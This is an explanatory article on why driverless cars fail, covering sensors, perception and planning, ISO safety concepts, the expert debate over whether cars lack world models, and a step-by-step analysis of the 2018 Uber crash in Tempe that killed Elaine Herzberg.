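# Why self-driving cars fail: missing understanding, sensing limits, rare situations and gaps in rules

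## How a driverless car decides, and four ways it can fail

In a self-driving car, computers do some or all of the driving. Universities and companies have built experimental versions since the 1980s, and the public has been able to ride in driverless taxis since 2020. Waymo, which leads the American industry, began as a Google project in 2009. By August 2026 its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

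Driverless cars still make serious mistakes, and people who study those mistakes disagree about the causes. Some blame the sensors. Others blame situations so rare that nobody had prepared the software for them, or driving rules that were missing or given the wrong priority. Still others argue that the cars don't understand how the world works. Knowing how a car gets from sensing a scene to applying the brakes helps to tell these explanations apart.

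### Who is driving, and where

Advertisers and journalists use "self-driving" for two kinds of product. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human driver. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it at all times.

SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Systems up to Level 2 assist the driver, while those at Level 3 and above count as an ADS. The International Organization for Standardization reproduces the scale in a safety standard for such systems (ISO, 2022). At Level 2, the system controls steering and speed, but the driver watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. At Level 3, the system watches the road, but a human must stay ready to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless robotaxi, handles emergencies itself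 but is limited in where and when it can drive. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

After a crash with driver assistance, an investigator has to explain why the system erred and why the human did not catch the error. ISO gives the example of a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free highway system is running. When the driver's seat is empty, the investigator has to explain only the system's error.

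A self-driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its maker designed it to drive in, including roads, weather and speeds. A robotaxi's ODD might include one city's streets at up to 45 mph, day and night, but exclude snow. If snow starts to fall, a Level 4 car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. A failure inside the ODD means the system fell short of its maker's design, while a failure outside it also raises the question of why the car was still driving.

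### From a ball to the brakes

Suppose a car with an ADS is travelling along a residential street at 25 mph, or about 11 metres per second. A ball rolls out from between two parked vans 25 metres ahead.

Waymo's cars carry three main kinds of sensor. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance to an object is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from the ball comes back after about 170 nanoseconds, and many such echoes together give the ball's position and shape in three dimensions. Cameras record colour and texture, so the car uses them to read street signs and tell red lights from green ones. Radar sends out radio waves and measures speed from the change in the echo's frequency. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) stresses that radar also works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's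 view. Radar adds little for the ball, because rubber reflects radio waves weakly and radar measures speed only along the line of sight, whereas the ball is rolling across it. Tesla relies on cameras, without lidar or radar.

Perception turns sensor data into a description of what is around the car and where it is. *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) divides it into several tasks. Sensor fusion combines measurements from different sensors. Some systems find objects separately in each sensor's data and then merge the results, while others merge the raw data first and then look for objects. Detection picks out the ball and labels it. Tracking links the ball in one frame to the ball in the next. If it has moved 30 centimetres in a tenth of a second, it is rolling at 3 metres per second. Localisation works out the car's own position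 from satellite signals, motion sensors and a stored map.

The next stage, prediction, estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, so the ball will cross it in just over a second. The car needs more than two seconds to reach the ball's path. By this estimate, the car won't hit the ball and could keep its speed.

A careful human driver brakes anyway, because a child may run after the ball. Suppose a child does, a second and a half after the ball appears. A car that has kept going at 25 mph is by then about 8 metres away, and it needs about 9 metres to stop on a dry road, even if it brakes hard with no delay. If it had started braking half a second after the ball appeared, it would have stopped with about 10 metres to spare. Good prediction therefore has to include people the sensors have not yet detected.

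Planning sets the car's own path and speed. Dai divides it into three levels. Route planning selects the streets to the destination. Behavioural planning selects a manoeuvre, in this case slowing down and being ready to stop. Motion planning works out the exact path and speed. Control software then sends commands to the motors that operate the steering, accelerator and brakes.

The stored map supports most of these steps. Waymo calls its map a "prior", meaning information the system has before the sensors collect any data. The map helps where visibility is poor or the road layout is complicated, and it frees computing power for whatever is new or moving. No map shows the ball or this morning's roadworks, so a system that relied too heavily on its map would make mistakes where the street had changed since the last update.

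Driverless cars can also get help from remote assistance staff, who answer the car's queries or suggest a path, usually without steering it. They would be too slow to help with the ball. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and a person then needs time to take in the scene. Remote assistance is better suited to less urgent problems, such as the construction site with an odd arrangement of cones described in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The car's software sends a query about which lane the cones close, and an agent looks at live camera feeds and a 3D picture of the software's output before answering. In the hardest cases the agent proposes a path, which the software can reject. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, far too few for continuous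 remote driving.

Other companies describe similar arrangements. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Ed Markey that its remote staff cannot drive its vehicles, and that a truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request goes unanswered. Tesla, by contrast, lets its remote staff take direct control as a last resort, according to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. Markey's office questioned seven companies and none disclosed how often humans step in, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a robotaxi's apparent competence comes from people.

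### Separate stages or one network

Early developers built perception, prediction and planning as separate programs, often with further programs inside them. Waymo, for example, mentions one that detects pedestrians and another that detects when a light turns green. This design lets engineers read what passes from one stage to the next. If the car hits the child, they can check the logs to see whether perception listed a ball and where prediction expected it to go. But someone must decide in advance what each stage passes on. If the record for a pedestrian only has fields for position and speed, the planner can't take into account that the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

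An end-to-end model is one trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path, without separately built stages. Engineers don't have to list what matters, because training adjusts the whole network according to how good its final output was. Tesla moved to this design after years of using modular code. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the old code was easier to debug but that human values proved very hard to write as code. Axios also names Wayve and Waabi, two younger companies, as builders of end-to-end systems.

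Waymo's current design falls in between. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with three parts. A sensor fusion encoder quickly processes camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and richer learned descriptions. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. A separate validation layer then checks that path against physical limits and traffic law.

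In a post covered by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy portrayed most competitors as still keeping perception, planning and control separate. That is at best half right about Waymo. During training, error signals run backwards through all three parts of Waymo's model, which is why Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not how it is laid out. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the modules in their own systems, and points to a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's published diagram. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met its safety bar. That may well be true, but Waymo also has an interest in saying so, because it has the biggest head start in the older methods.

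The leading developers of 2026 all use large trained networks to drive their cars, but they differ in how many intermediate outputs between sensor and steering a person can read. Crash investigators can use a list of detected objects as evidence of what went wrong, and they have much less evidence when the network doesn't produce one.

### Four candidate causes

A sensing limit causes a failure when the sensors deliver the information the car needs too late or not at all. For example, low sun might shine straight into the cameras of a car without lidar, so that the ball doesn't show up in the image until it is under the bumper. Better software would not have helped. As Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios, "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much."

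An edge case is a situation so rare or unusual that design, training and testing did not cover it. An example would be an inflatable ball three metres high that breaks loose from a parade and rolls down the street towards the car. Developers look for such events in simulation because, as Waymo admits, nobody can find all of them on the road.

A rule gap can be in the software or in the law. A software gap is a driving rule that is missing, wrong or given the wrong priority. A programmer who wants to stop cars braking for litter might tell the planner to ignore anything less than 30 centimetres high, which would make it ignore footballs too. A legal gap occurs when the law doesn't say what a driverless car must do. For example, an officer might stop an empty car for an illegal turn when the traffic code allows fines only against drivers. Legislators and regulators have begun to fill these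 gaps. After robotaxis blocked emergency crews, Texas adopted rules that require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Federal vehicle rules had been written for vehicles with a human at the controls, but in July 2026 US regulators cleared the way for robotaxis without steering wheels, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

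Missing understanding is a failure to infer what a situation means, or what will follow from an action, even though the needed information was available. Here the sensors detect the ball in time, and the software correctly labels it and computes its path. The car still keeps its speed because nothing in its processing connects balls with children. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire beside a lane that is physically clear. The lane has enough free space to drive through, and the only reason to turn round is what the fire means.

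Many researchers tie this ability to a world model, a representation that lets a system predict how a scene will change, including after actions it has not taken. Waymo uses the term for its own model. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network actually has such a representation.

### Why one crash can fit several causes

The four terms describe different kinds of things, so more than one can apply to the same crash. If the car drives into the parade ball, all four apply. The event is very rare. The glossy vinyl scatters the laser pulses, so the lidar returns are patchy. The software labels the ball as a van and predicts that it will stay in its lane. No rule covers large objects that roll.

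One way to separate them is to ask, for each, what change would have prevented the outcome.

| Candidate cause | What it describes | The change that would have prevented the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing limit | A component | Better or earlier sensor data, with the same software |
| Edge case | A situation | More such situations in design, training and testing |
| Rule gap | An instruction, in code or in law | A new, corrected or re-ranked rule |
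| Missing understanding | An ability | A better inference from the same data |

Often more than one change would have prevented the failure. The questions are still useful, especially for checking claims of missing understanding. That term applies only where the information was available, so anyone who uses it first has to show that the sensors had delivered what was needed while there was still time to act.

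The rarity of a situation explains why the developer did not find the weakness earlier, but not why the system could not cope. Most human drivers have never met a three-metre ball either, and they would probably stop for one. "It was an edge case" and "it did not understand" can therefore explain different things about the same event, and some of the argument over which cause dominates comes from treating them as competing explanations.

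### Broken parts and parts that are not good enough

An older car industry standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a lidar whose laser has burnt out or a program that crashes. It assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers the cases in which that assumption fails, where the car does something dangerous even though every part works as designed.

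ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and recognises two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a fault in the description of what the system should do. ISO gives the example of an incomplete requirement for following distance, which leaves the car too close to the vehicle in front. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor whose range is too short or a computer that is too slow.

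Either weakness can remain harmless in a car for years until the car meets a triggering condition, ISO's term for the specific circumstance that sets off the dangerous reaction. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. A full explanation needs both the triggering condition, which is whatever about that stretch of road led to the mistake, and the performance insufficiency, which is the poor accuracy of the system's perception. ISO also allows for insufficiencies that cause harm only when they coincide in two or more elements.

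Most of the four causes fit these terms fairly easily. A sensing limit is a performance insufficiency, and a rule gap in the software is an insufficiency of specification. An edge case is a triggering condition that nobody foresaw. The causes still overlap in these terms. Another of ISO's examples, an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, is both an edge case and a rule gap.

Missing understanding has no obvious place in the ISO standard. ISO intends the standard for functions in which "proper situational awareness is essential to safety", but defines situational awareness only as "understanding of the situation". An engineer could record the car's failure to slow down for the ball as a performance insufficiency, because its prediction was weak, or as an insufficiency of specification, because nobody had required it to expect a child. The choice affects the repair. Engineers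 would retrain a model to fix weak prediction, but they would write a new requirement to fix an incomplete specification, and a requirement about balls would not cover a child chasing a dog.

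## The dispute over understanding, and what evidence could settle it

Training a car to handle balls in the road won't help it handle dogs unless it learns something more general, such as that children run after things. The dispute over why driverless cars fail is mostly about how much of this general learning happens. The psychologist Gary Marcus, the engineer Missy Cummings and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think there is far too little. Waymo and other developers think steady engineering can close the gap. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, agrees with the critics that the software has no common sense, but he thinks a car can still be safe if it can detect when it needs help and request it.

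### The argument that common sense is missing

In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* (August 2023), Marcus repeated an argument he had been making since at least 2016. He argued that machine learning works to the extent that new situations resemble the training data, and that cars keep encountering situations that don't. People get through these by reasoning, whereas he says the systems "are just memorizing things". For example, a person who has hardly ever seen a parade notices the crowd and waits, but a car might not even recognise the crowd as people. Marcus conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem since 2016, which helps his opponents because it shows that developers can make some unfamiliar conditions familiar. His answer is that there will always be more unfamiliar situations, and he pointed to a driverless car that had just got stuck in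 concrete.

Cummings is a robotics professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote in 2023 that the AI in these cars makes statistical guesses, much as a chatbot does, and cannot "understand" a situation or its context. Her best example is a crash in June 2022. A robotaxi from Cruise, a company that General Motors has since closed, began a left turn across traffic and then stopped in the middle of the intersection. Its software had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, but that car was going too fast to turn and hit the robotaxi. To take a bend with a 10-metre radius at 40 mph, a car would need a sideways force of more than three times its own weight, and ordinary tyres can provide a force only about equal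 to its weight.

By 2026 Cummings was putting more weight on how companies build and test their software. In The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), she suggested that Waymo's trouble came from a shift towards end-to-end learning, and saw "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture". In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), she complained that companies test too little to know whether their world models are good enough. She may be right about both and still hold her older view, but a failure caused by a hasty redesign would not show that a better network could never understand the road.

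LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the most exact about what he thinks is missing. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss his definition of a world model. It takes the present state of the world, s, and an action the system is considering, a, and predicts the state that will follow:

s′ = f(s, a)

With such a model, the car that sees the ball could compare the results of braking, swerving and keeping its speed, and then choose. Without one, a system goes straight from the state to an action, for example by imitating what drivers did in similar scenes. It may well brake for the ball, but it can't work out what would happen if it didn't. After Tesla recalled 2 million cars, an article in The Conversation argued that self-driving cars need this ability, which it called counterfactual reasoning.

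According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun said that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might be dangerous. His slides for the lecture, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), apply the point to driving by contrasting 17-year-olds, who can learn to drive in 20 hours, with the Level 5 car, which still doesn't exist. By his own figures, though, a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four, so the teenager's 20 hours build on years of experience. The comparison supports his claim that a good world model makes learning quick, but it doesn't show that slow learners drive badly. A car that needed a million hours of practice might still drive well. LeCun also has a commercial stake in world models as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build them.

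The term "world model" causes some of the disagreement. Waymo calls the large model behind its cars "a versatile, state-of-the-art world model". Waymo (2026) also uses the name Waymo World Model for a simulator that generates artificial camera and lidar data. In his slides, LeCun says a world model should not be a simulator or a video generator. Waymo can therefore have a world model by its own definition but not by LeCun's. The label doesn't establish whether the software in the car can predict the results of actions it has not taken, which is what matters for a crash.

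### The argument that the engineering is unfinished

Waymo uses driving mistakes to improve its software. An AI program called the Critic searches driving records for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation before release. Waymo says this cycle lets it "systematically address the long tail", meaning the huge number of situations that are each very rare. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI work, also expects gradual progress. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, by the blogger strangecosmos, quotes him describing "a march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes about the same amount of work.

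Few developers now say that more examples are enough. Waymo writes that a car must grasp the intent behind a police officer's hand signals, and it uses its vision-language model to help with such scenes. Ed Olson, the chief executive of May Mobility, goes further. He told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case is like playing Pokémon and "doesn't work very well", because the system keeps encountering new ones. He wants software that can reason about how people behave, as a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons can. His view is closer to Marcus's than to the view that more data will be enough, although he thinks engineers can build the missing ability.

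How much patching can improve safety depends on how many kinds of rare situations there are. Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that there may be so many that their combined risk stays large even though each is very unlikely. Suppose, for example, that a fleet runs into a troublesome rare situation once every 10,000 miles, and its engineers fix each kind perfectly after the fleet first encounters it.

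- If there are 10,000 kinds, each turning up once in 100 million miles, the fleet will have met about 86% of them after 200 million miles. Trouble now comes once every 74,000 miles.
- If there are a million kinds, each turning up once in 10 billion miles, the fleet will have met only 2% of them. It is hardly any safer than when it started.

At first, nobody could use failure rates to tell these two fleets apart. The calculation also assumes that each fix covers only one kind of situation. If each fix in the second fleet covered a hundred related kinds, that fleet would improve exactly as fast as the first. Marcus and Waymo are in effect arguing about how many kinds of situation each fix covers. The number is close to one if the cars only memorise, but it could be very large if they learn something general.

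### The argument that knowing when to ask is enough

Koopman writes that machine learning "has no common sense", but he doesn't conclude that driverless cars must be unsafe. In his view, developers can never catch all the edge cases, and safety depends on whether they catch enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. Remote human assistants supply the common sense the software lacks. For this to work, the car has to detect when it needs help. The assistants then need good information about the scene, enough time and control to resolve the problem, and training and supervision that keep mistakes rare.

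The car's part is the hardest. Koopman admits that machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they have not learned to handle. LeCun thinks future AI systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are, which suggests he doesn't consider the problem solved either. Detecting that something is odd may still be easier than understanding it. A car could detect that a street with a parade looks unlike anything in its training data without understanding what a parade is.

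Requesting help won't work when every part of the scene is familiar. In one of Koopman's own examples, a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is a pedestrian resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car must stay where it is until the worker turns the sign. A car that missed the difference would probably not request help. Even when it does, the answer may take tens of seconds.

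In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that a robotaxi must be no more dangerous than a careful, competent human driver in each situation, considered separately. If a system handles a situation badly, Koopman would shrink the ODD until the developer has fixed the problem. A regulator can apply this standard without knowing what goes on inside the network. The approach still depends on understanding, but some of it comes from remote staff and some from the engineers who decide where the car may drive.

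Koopman's use of "edge case" is less helpful for finding causes. He holds that any mistake without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case, because it shows that the system's training was inadequate. This definition stops companies from using rarity as an excuse, but if every software mistake is an edge case, the term can't distinguish one mistake from another. Under the narrower definition, the situation itself must be rare or unusual, so a given crash may turn out not to involve an edge case.

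### From one failure to a missing world model

In 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet twice, once because cars could drive into flooded roads and once because they could enter closed freeway construction zones. In *Autonomous cars need common sense*, Igal Raichelgauz, who runs the driving-software company Autobrains, argues that these faults, though technically different, both show that the cars lack common sense. He reasons that an experienced driver knows that standing water may hide a washed-out road and that a barrier means "do not enter".

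The conclusion doesn't follow without evidence about what happened inside the car's driving system. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a DoNews column on the construction-zone recall, distinguishes cars that failed to recognise the closure from cars that prioritised avoiding another risk. Both faults put the car in the same place, but the first looks like a perception problem and the second like a planning problem.

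People with good world models also do what these cars did. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that had stopped with its stop arms out. The car behind the Waymo also passed the bus, as did six vehicles in all, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). This doesn't show that the driver behind the Waymo couldn't predict what happens when a car hits a child. People get distracted or impatient, or copy the car in front. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, adds that human common sense also causes crashes, as when a driver goes through a pile of leaves that hides a tree trunk.

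Sometimes a failure that looks like missing understanding has a more ordinary cause. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos blocked intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark, as if waiting for a green light. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces Waymo's explanation that the cars were designed to treat dark lights as four-way stops, but sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation first, and these requests piled up.

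A failure is evidence that a car lacks a world model only to the extent that cars without one are more likely to fail that way than cars with one. Suppose cars without a world model would drive into a flooded road six times out of ten, and cars with one three times out of ten. A single such failure would then double the odds that the car lacks a world model, which is useful but far from proof. If the sensors gave no sign of the water, both kinds of car would fail equally often, and the failure would not change the odds. The calculation should also include the unfamiliar situations that a car handled well, most of which news reports leave out.

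The claim that a network has "no world model" is too broad. A network might predict very well how cars move but have no model of water. The claim that it failed to predict one particular consequence is narrower, but an investigator has some chance of proving it.

### Five questions for every case

Investigators can learn more by tracing a failure through the car's software, from sensors to brakes, and then examining what happened after the repair.

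| Question | Where to look | What the answer favours |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sensors register the thing? | Sensor recordings | "No" or "too late" favours a sensing limit |
| Did the software identify it correctly? | Lists of detected objects | "No" favours an edge case if the thing was rare, or missing understanding if the rest of the scene made clear what it was |
| Did the software correctly predict its behaviour and the consequences of acting? | Predicted paths and the options the planner considered | "No", after "yes" to the questions above, favours missing understanding |
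| Did a rule exist, and did something outrank it? | Code, recall filings and traffic law | A missing or outranked rule favours a rule gap |
| Did the fix hold in similar but new situations? | Tests and incidents after the update | "Yes" favours a narrow fault, while "no" favours missing understanding or a wrong diagnosis |

For the Cruise left turn, the answer to the third question is "no". The software evidently detected the oncoming car, since it predicted a path for it, but that path was physically impossible. The error is therefore fairly good evidence of missing understanding. However, a simple check on how fast a car can turn would also have caught it, so an engineer could call it a rule gap. The fifth question helps to distinguish between these explanations. If engineers added the check for cars and the software then predicted impossible turns for motorcycles, the missing rule would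 seem to be part of a broader problem.

A second Cruise crash is harder to classify. In March 2023 a robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. The lidar had detected the bus correctly, so a sensing limit did not cause the crash. Cruise said that a faulty model had predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected the correct lidar data. Cummings treats the crash as a sign of models that have not kept up with new kinds of vehicle, which would make it something like an edge case. But a driver can avoid the part of a bus straight ahead without knowing how long the bus is, so the problem may have been that the software gave an assumption priority over a measurement.

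### Changing one factor at a time

A factor caused a crash if changing it, with everything else held fixed, would have prevented the crash. This test is counterfactual because it concerns something that did not happen. It requires the same kind of reasoning that LeCun wants from the car.

Any of several changes would have prevented the bus crash. If the bus had been an ordinary one, the software would have guessed its length correctly. If the model had included articulated buses, the software would have put the rear in the right place. If the lidar data had overruled the guess, the length would not have mattered. The type of bus, the gap in the model and the reliance on the guess over the lidar data were all causes, because the crash needed all three together. People who ask for the single cause usually want to know which factor somebody should have changed. Cummings makes a similar point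 about the popular statistic that drivers cause 94% of crashes. NHTSA, which published it, warned against treating the driver's error as the cause of the crash, because it was only the last event in the causal chain.

The verdict on a crash can depend on which factor is changed in the comparison. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Education Week (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That estimate changes the driver but keeps the approach speed. If the Waymo had been going 15 mph and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the child. Braking with a given strength over a given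 distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here at least 17² − 6² = 253, and 15² is only 225. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, notes that companies take care to describe such conflicts as arising "suddenly". Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, so a careful driver might have slowed down well before the child ran out.

Engineers can't rerun a real crash, so they use simulation. Replaying the recording with one thing changed isn't enough, because the other cars would still move as they did in the original. If the simulated robotaxi brakes a second earlier, the driver behind it has to react. The simulation therefore needs to keep the drivers and their habits the same while letting their movements change. Waymo's simulator suits these tests because it lets engineers alter the driving inputs or the layout of a scene. However, the results depend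 on how realistic the simulated drivers are. Koopman worries about "AI talking to AI" and asks where the ground truth is.

Understanding is much harder to change on its own than a sensor reading or a rule. An engineer can give the planner the correct position of the bus and see whether the car brakes, but cannot add common sense without changing anything else. A more practical approach is to change what a scene means while changing its appearance as little as possible. A test based on Koopman's stop sign would keep the person, the pole and the sign, and vary only whether the pole stands in the ground or in the person's hand. If the car behaves the same way in both cases, it is not using the difference, even if its sensors recorded it. Researchers have run more systematic tests of causal learning in the laboratory.

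### When a fault comes back after a fix

A successful repair does not necessarily show what caused the failure. A company can stop its cars from entering closed freeway lanes by keeping them off freeways, without fixing whatever made them enter those lanes. A software update may also change many things at once, and the change that helped may not be the one described in the recall notice.

Luck can also explain why a fault doesn't recur after an update. Suppose a fault occurs on average once every 2 million miles, and the fleet drives 2 million miles after the update without the fault recurring. If the update did nothing, the chance of this would still be 37%. The fleet would need to drive about 6 million miles without a recurrence to bring that chance down to 5%.

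A failure that recurs after a fix shows more clearly that something is wrong, because the repair was incomplete, but it doesn't show why. Waymo's cars went on passing stopped school buses after a software fix in November 2025 and a recall in December. Koopman takes this as proof that the company's validation process can't be trusted, and thinks the recall notice's explanation doesn't match the videos. He also suspects that end-to-end networks are hard to correct once they have learned a wrong behaviour. Cummings blames the change of architecture, while Wendy Ju of Cornell Tech told The Verge that school buses require judgement between conflicting demands, which is difficult for software. Any of these problems would cause repeated violations, but only Ju's explanation is mainly about understanding.

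The most informative follow-up test uses situations that pose the same problem as the original failure but look different, and that the engineers did not have in mind when they wrote the fix. A car that has learned to stay out of flooded underpasses may only have learned what flooded underpasses look like. If it also stayed out of wet concrete without having trained on it, it would seem to have learned something about which surfaces can bear its weight.

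## Tempe 2018: a pedestrian detected but never identified as one

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental ADS, was driving itself, with a human operator at the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

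The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reproduces the software's record of the last seconds before the collision, including how it labelled Herzberg and where it predicted she would go. Most of the five questions have firm answers because of that record.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the kerb on its right, at a point with no crosswalk. The car was in the right-hand lane, travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown.

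| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
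| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |

Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away. The system tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. It alternated between two wrong predictions, neither of which put her in the car's path. Just after her label changed, it predicted that she would stay where she was. If the new label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would move along the left lane with the traffic, as a car or a cyclist would.

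At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer round her on the right. That plan would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Three tenths of a second later, the plan no longer worked, and the software labelled her a bicycle in the car's lane and predicted an imminent collision. This prediction may have been right partly by luck, because the software normally assumed that a bicycle in a lane would ride along it.

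### Three design choices

The labels mattered because Uber's software used them to predict movement. It combined a typical goal for each kind of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle, with the object's tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded that history. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says the software treated Herzberg as "a brand new object" each time. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software predicted that the new object would stay still.

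The discarded positions were enough to predict the crash nearly four seconds ahead. By the NTSB's measurements, Herzberg was about 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, about 6 metres from the kerb, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 metres per second. If she continued in a straight line at that pace, she would be about 13 metres from the kerb at the time of impact, within the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres.

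Uber's design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system could detect such people, contrary to the headline of Fink (2019), *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn't Detect People Outside of Crosswalks*, and it could predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept labelling them pedestrians. But it never assigned them the goal of crossing, so it could not predict one before their movement showed up in the data. The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this in one place to the failure to allow for jaywalkers and in another to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

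Finally, Uber delayed emergency braking. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking, or braking force that built up faster than a set limit. It then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car gave no alarm when it began. If the danger was still there afterwards, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

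Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression" and said it was meant to prevent false alarms, which can cause crashes by making a car brake hard for things that aren't there. An early account in Fortune by Meyer (2018) traced Herzberg's death to a similar trade-off, repeating a report that the software had detected her but decided it "didn't need to react right away". The NTSB's record points to an earlier error. The software predicted no collision for more than four seconds, so during that time there was no emergency braking to suppress.

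### Too late to stop

At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was doing 43 mph, or about 19 metres per second. The distance a car needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², that gives:

19² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 26 metres

At 19 metres per second, a car covers 26 metres in about 1.4 seconds. Braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact would therefore have stopped the car just short of Herzberg. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when she was about 23 metres away. This was already 0.2 seconds too late, and the software then delayed its response by another second.

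This calculation underestimates the stopping distance because it assumes full braking from the first instant. Uber let the braking rate rise by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². That limit increases the stopping distance to about 39 metres, and the car would have needed to start braking about two seconds before impact. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under the same limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph.

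The tyres and the road allowed much harder braking. Tempe police found that the SUV could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², enough to stop it from that speed in about 20 metres. An immediate emergency stop 1.2 seconds before impact could therefore have narrowly avoided the collision. Uber's limits on braking mattered more than the one-second delay alone.

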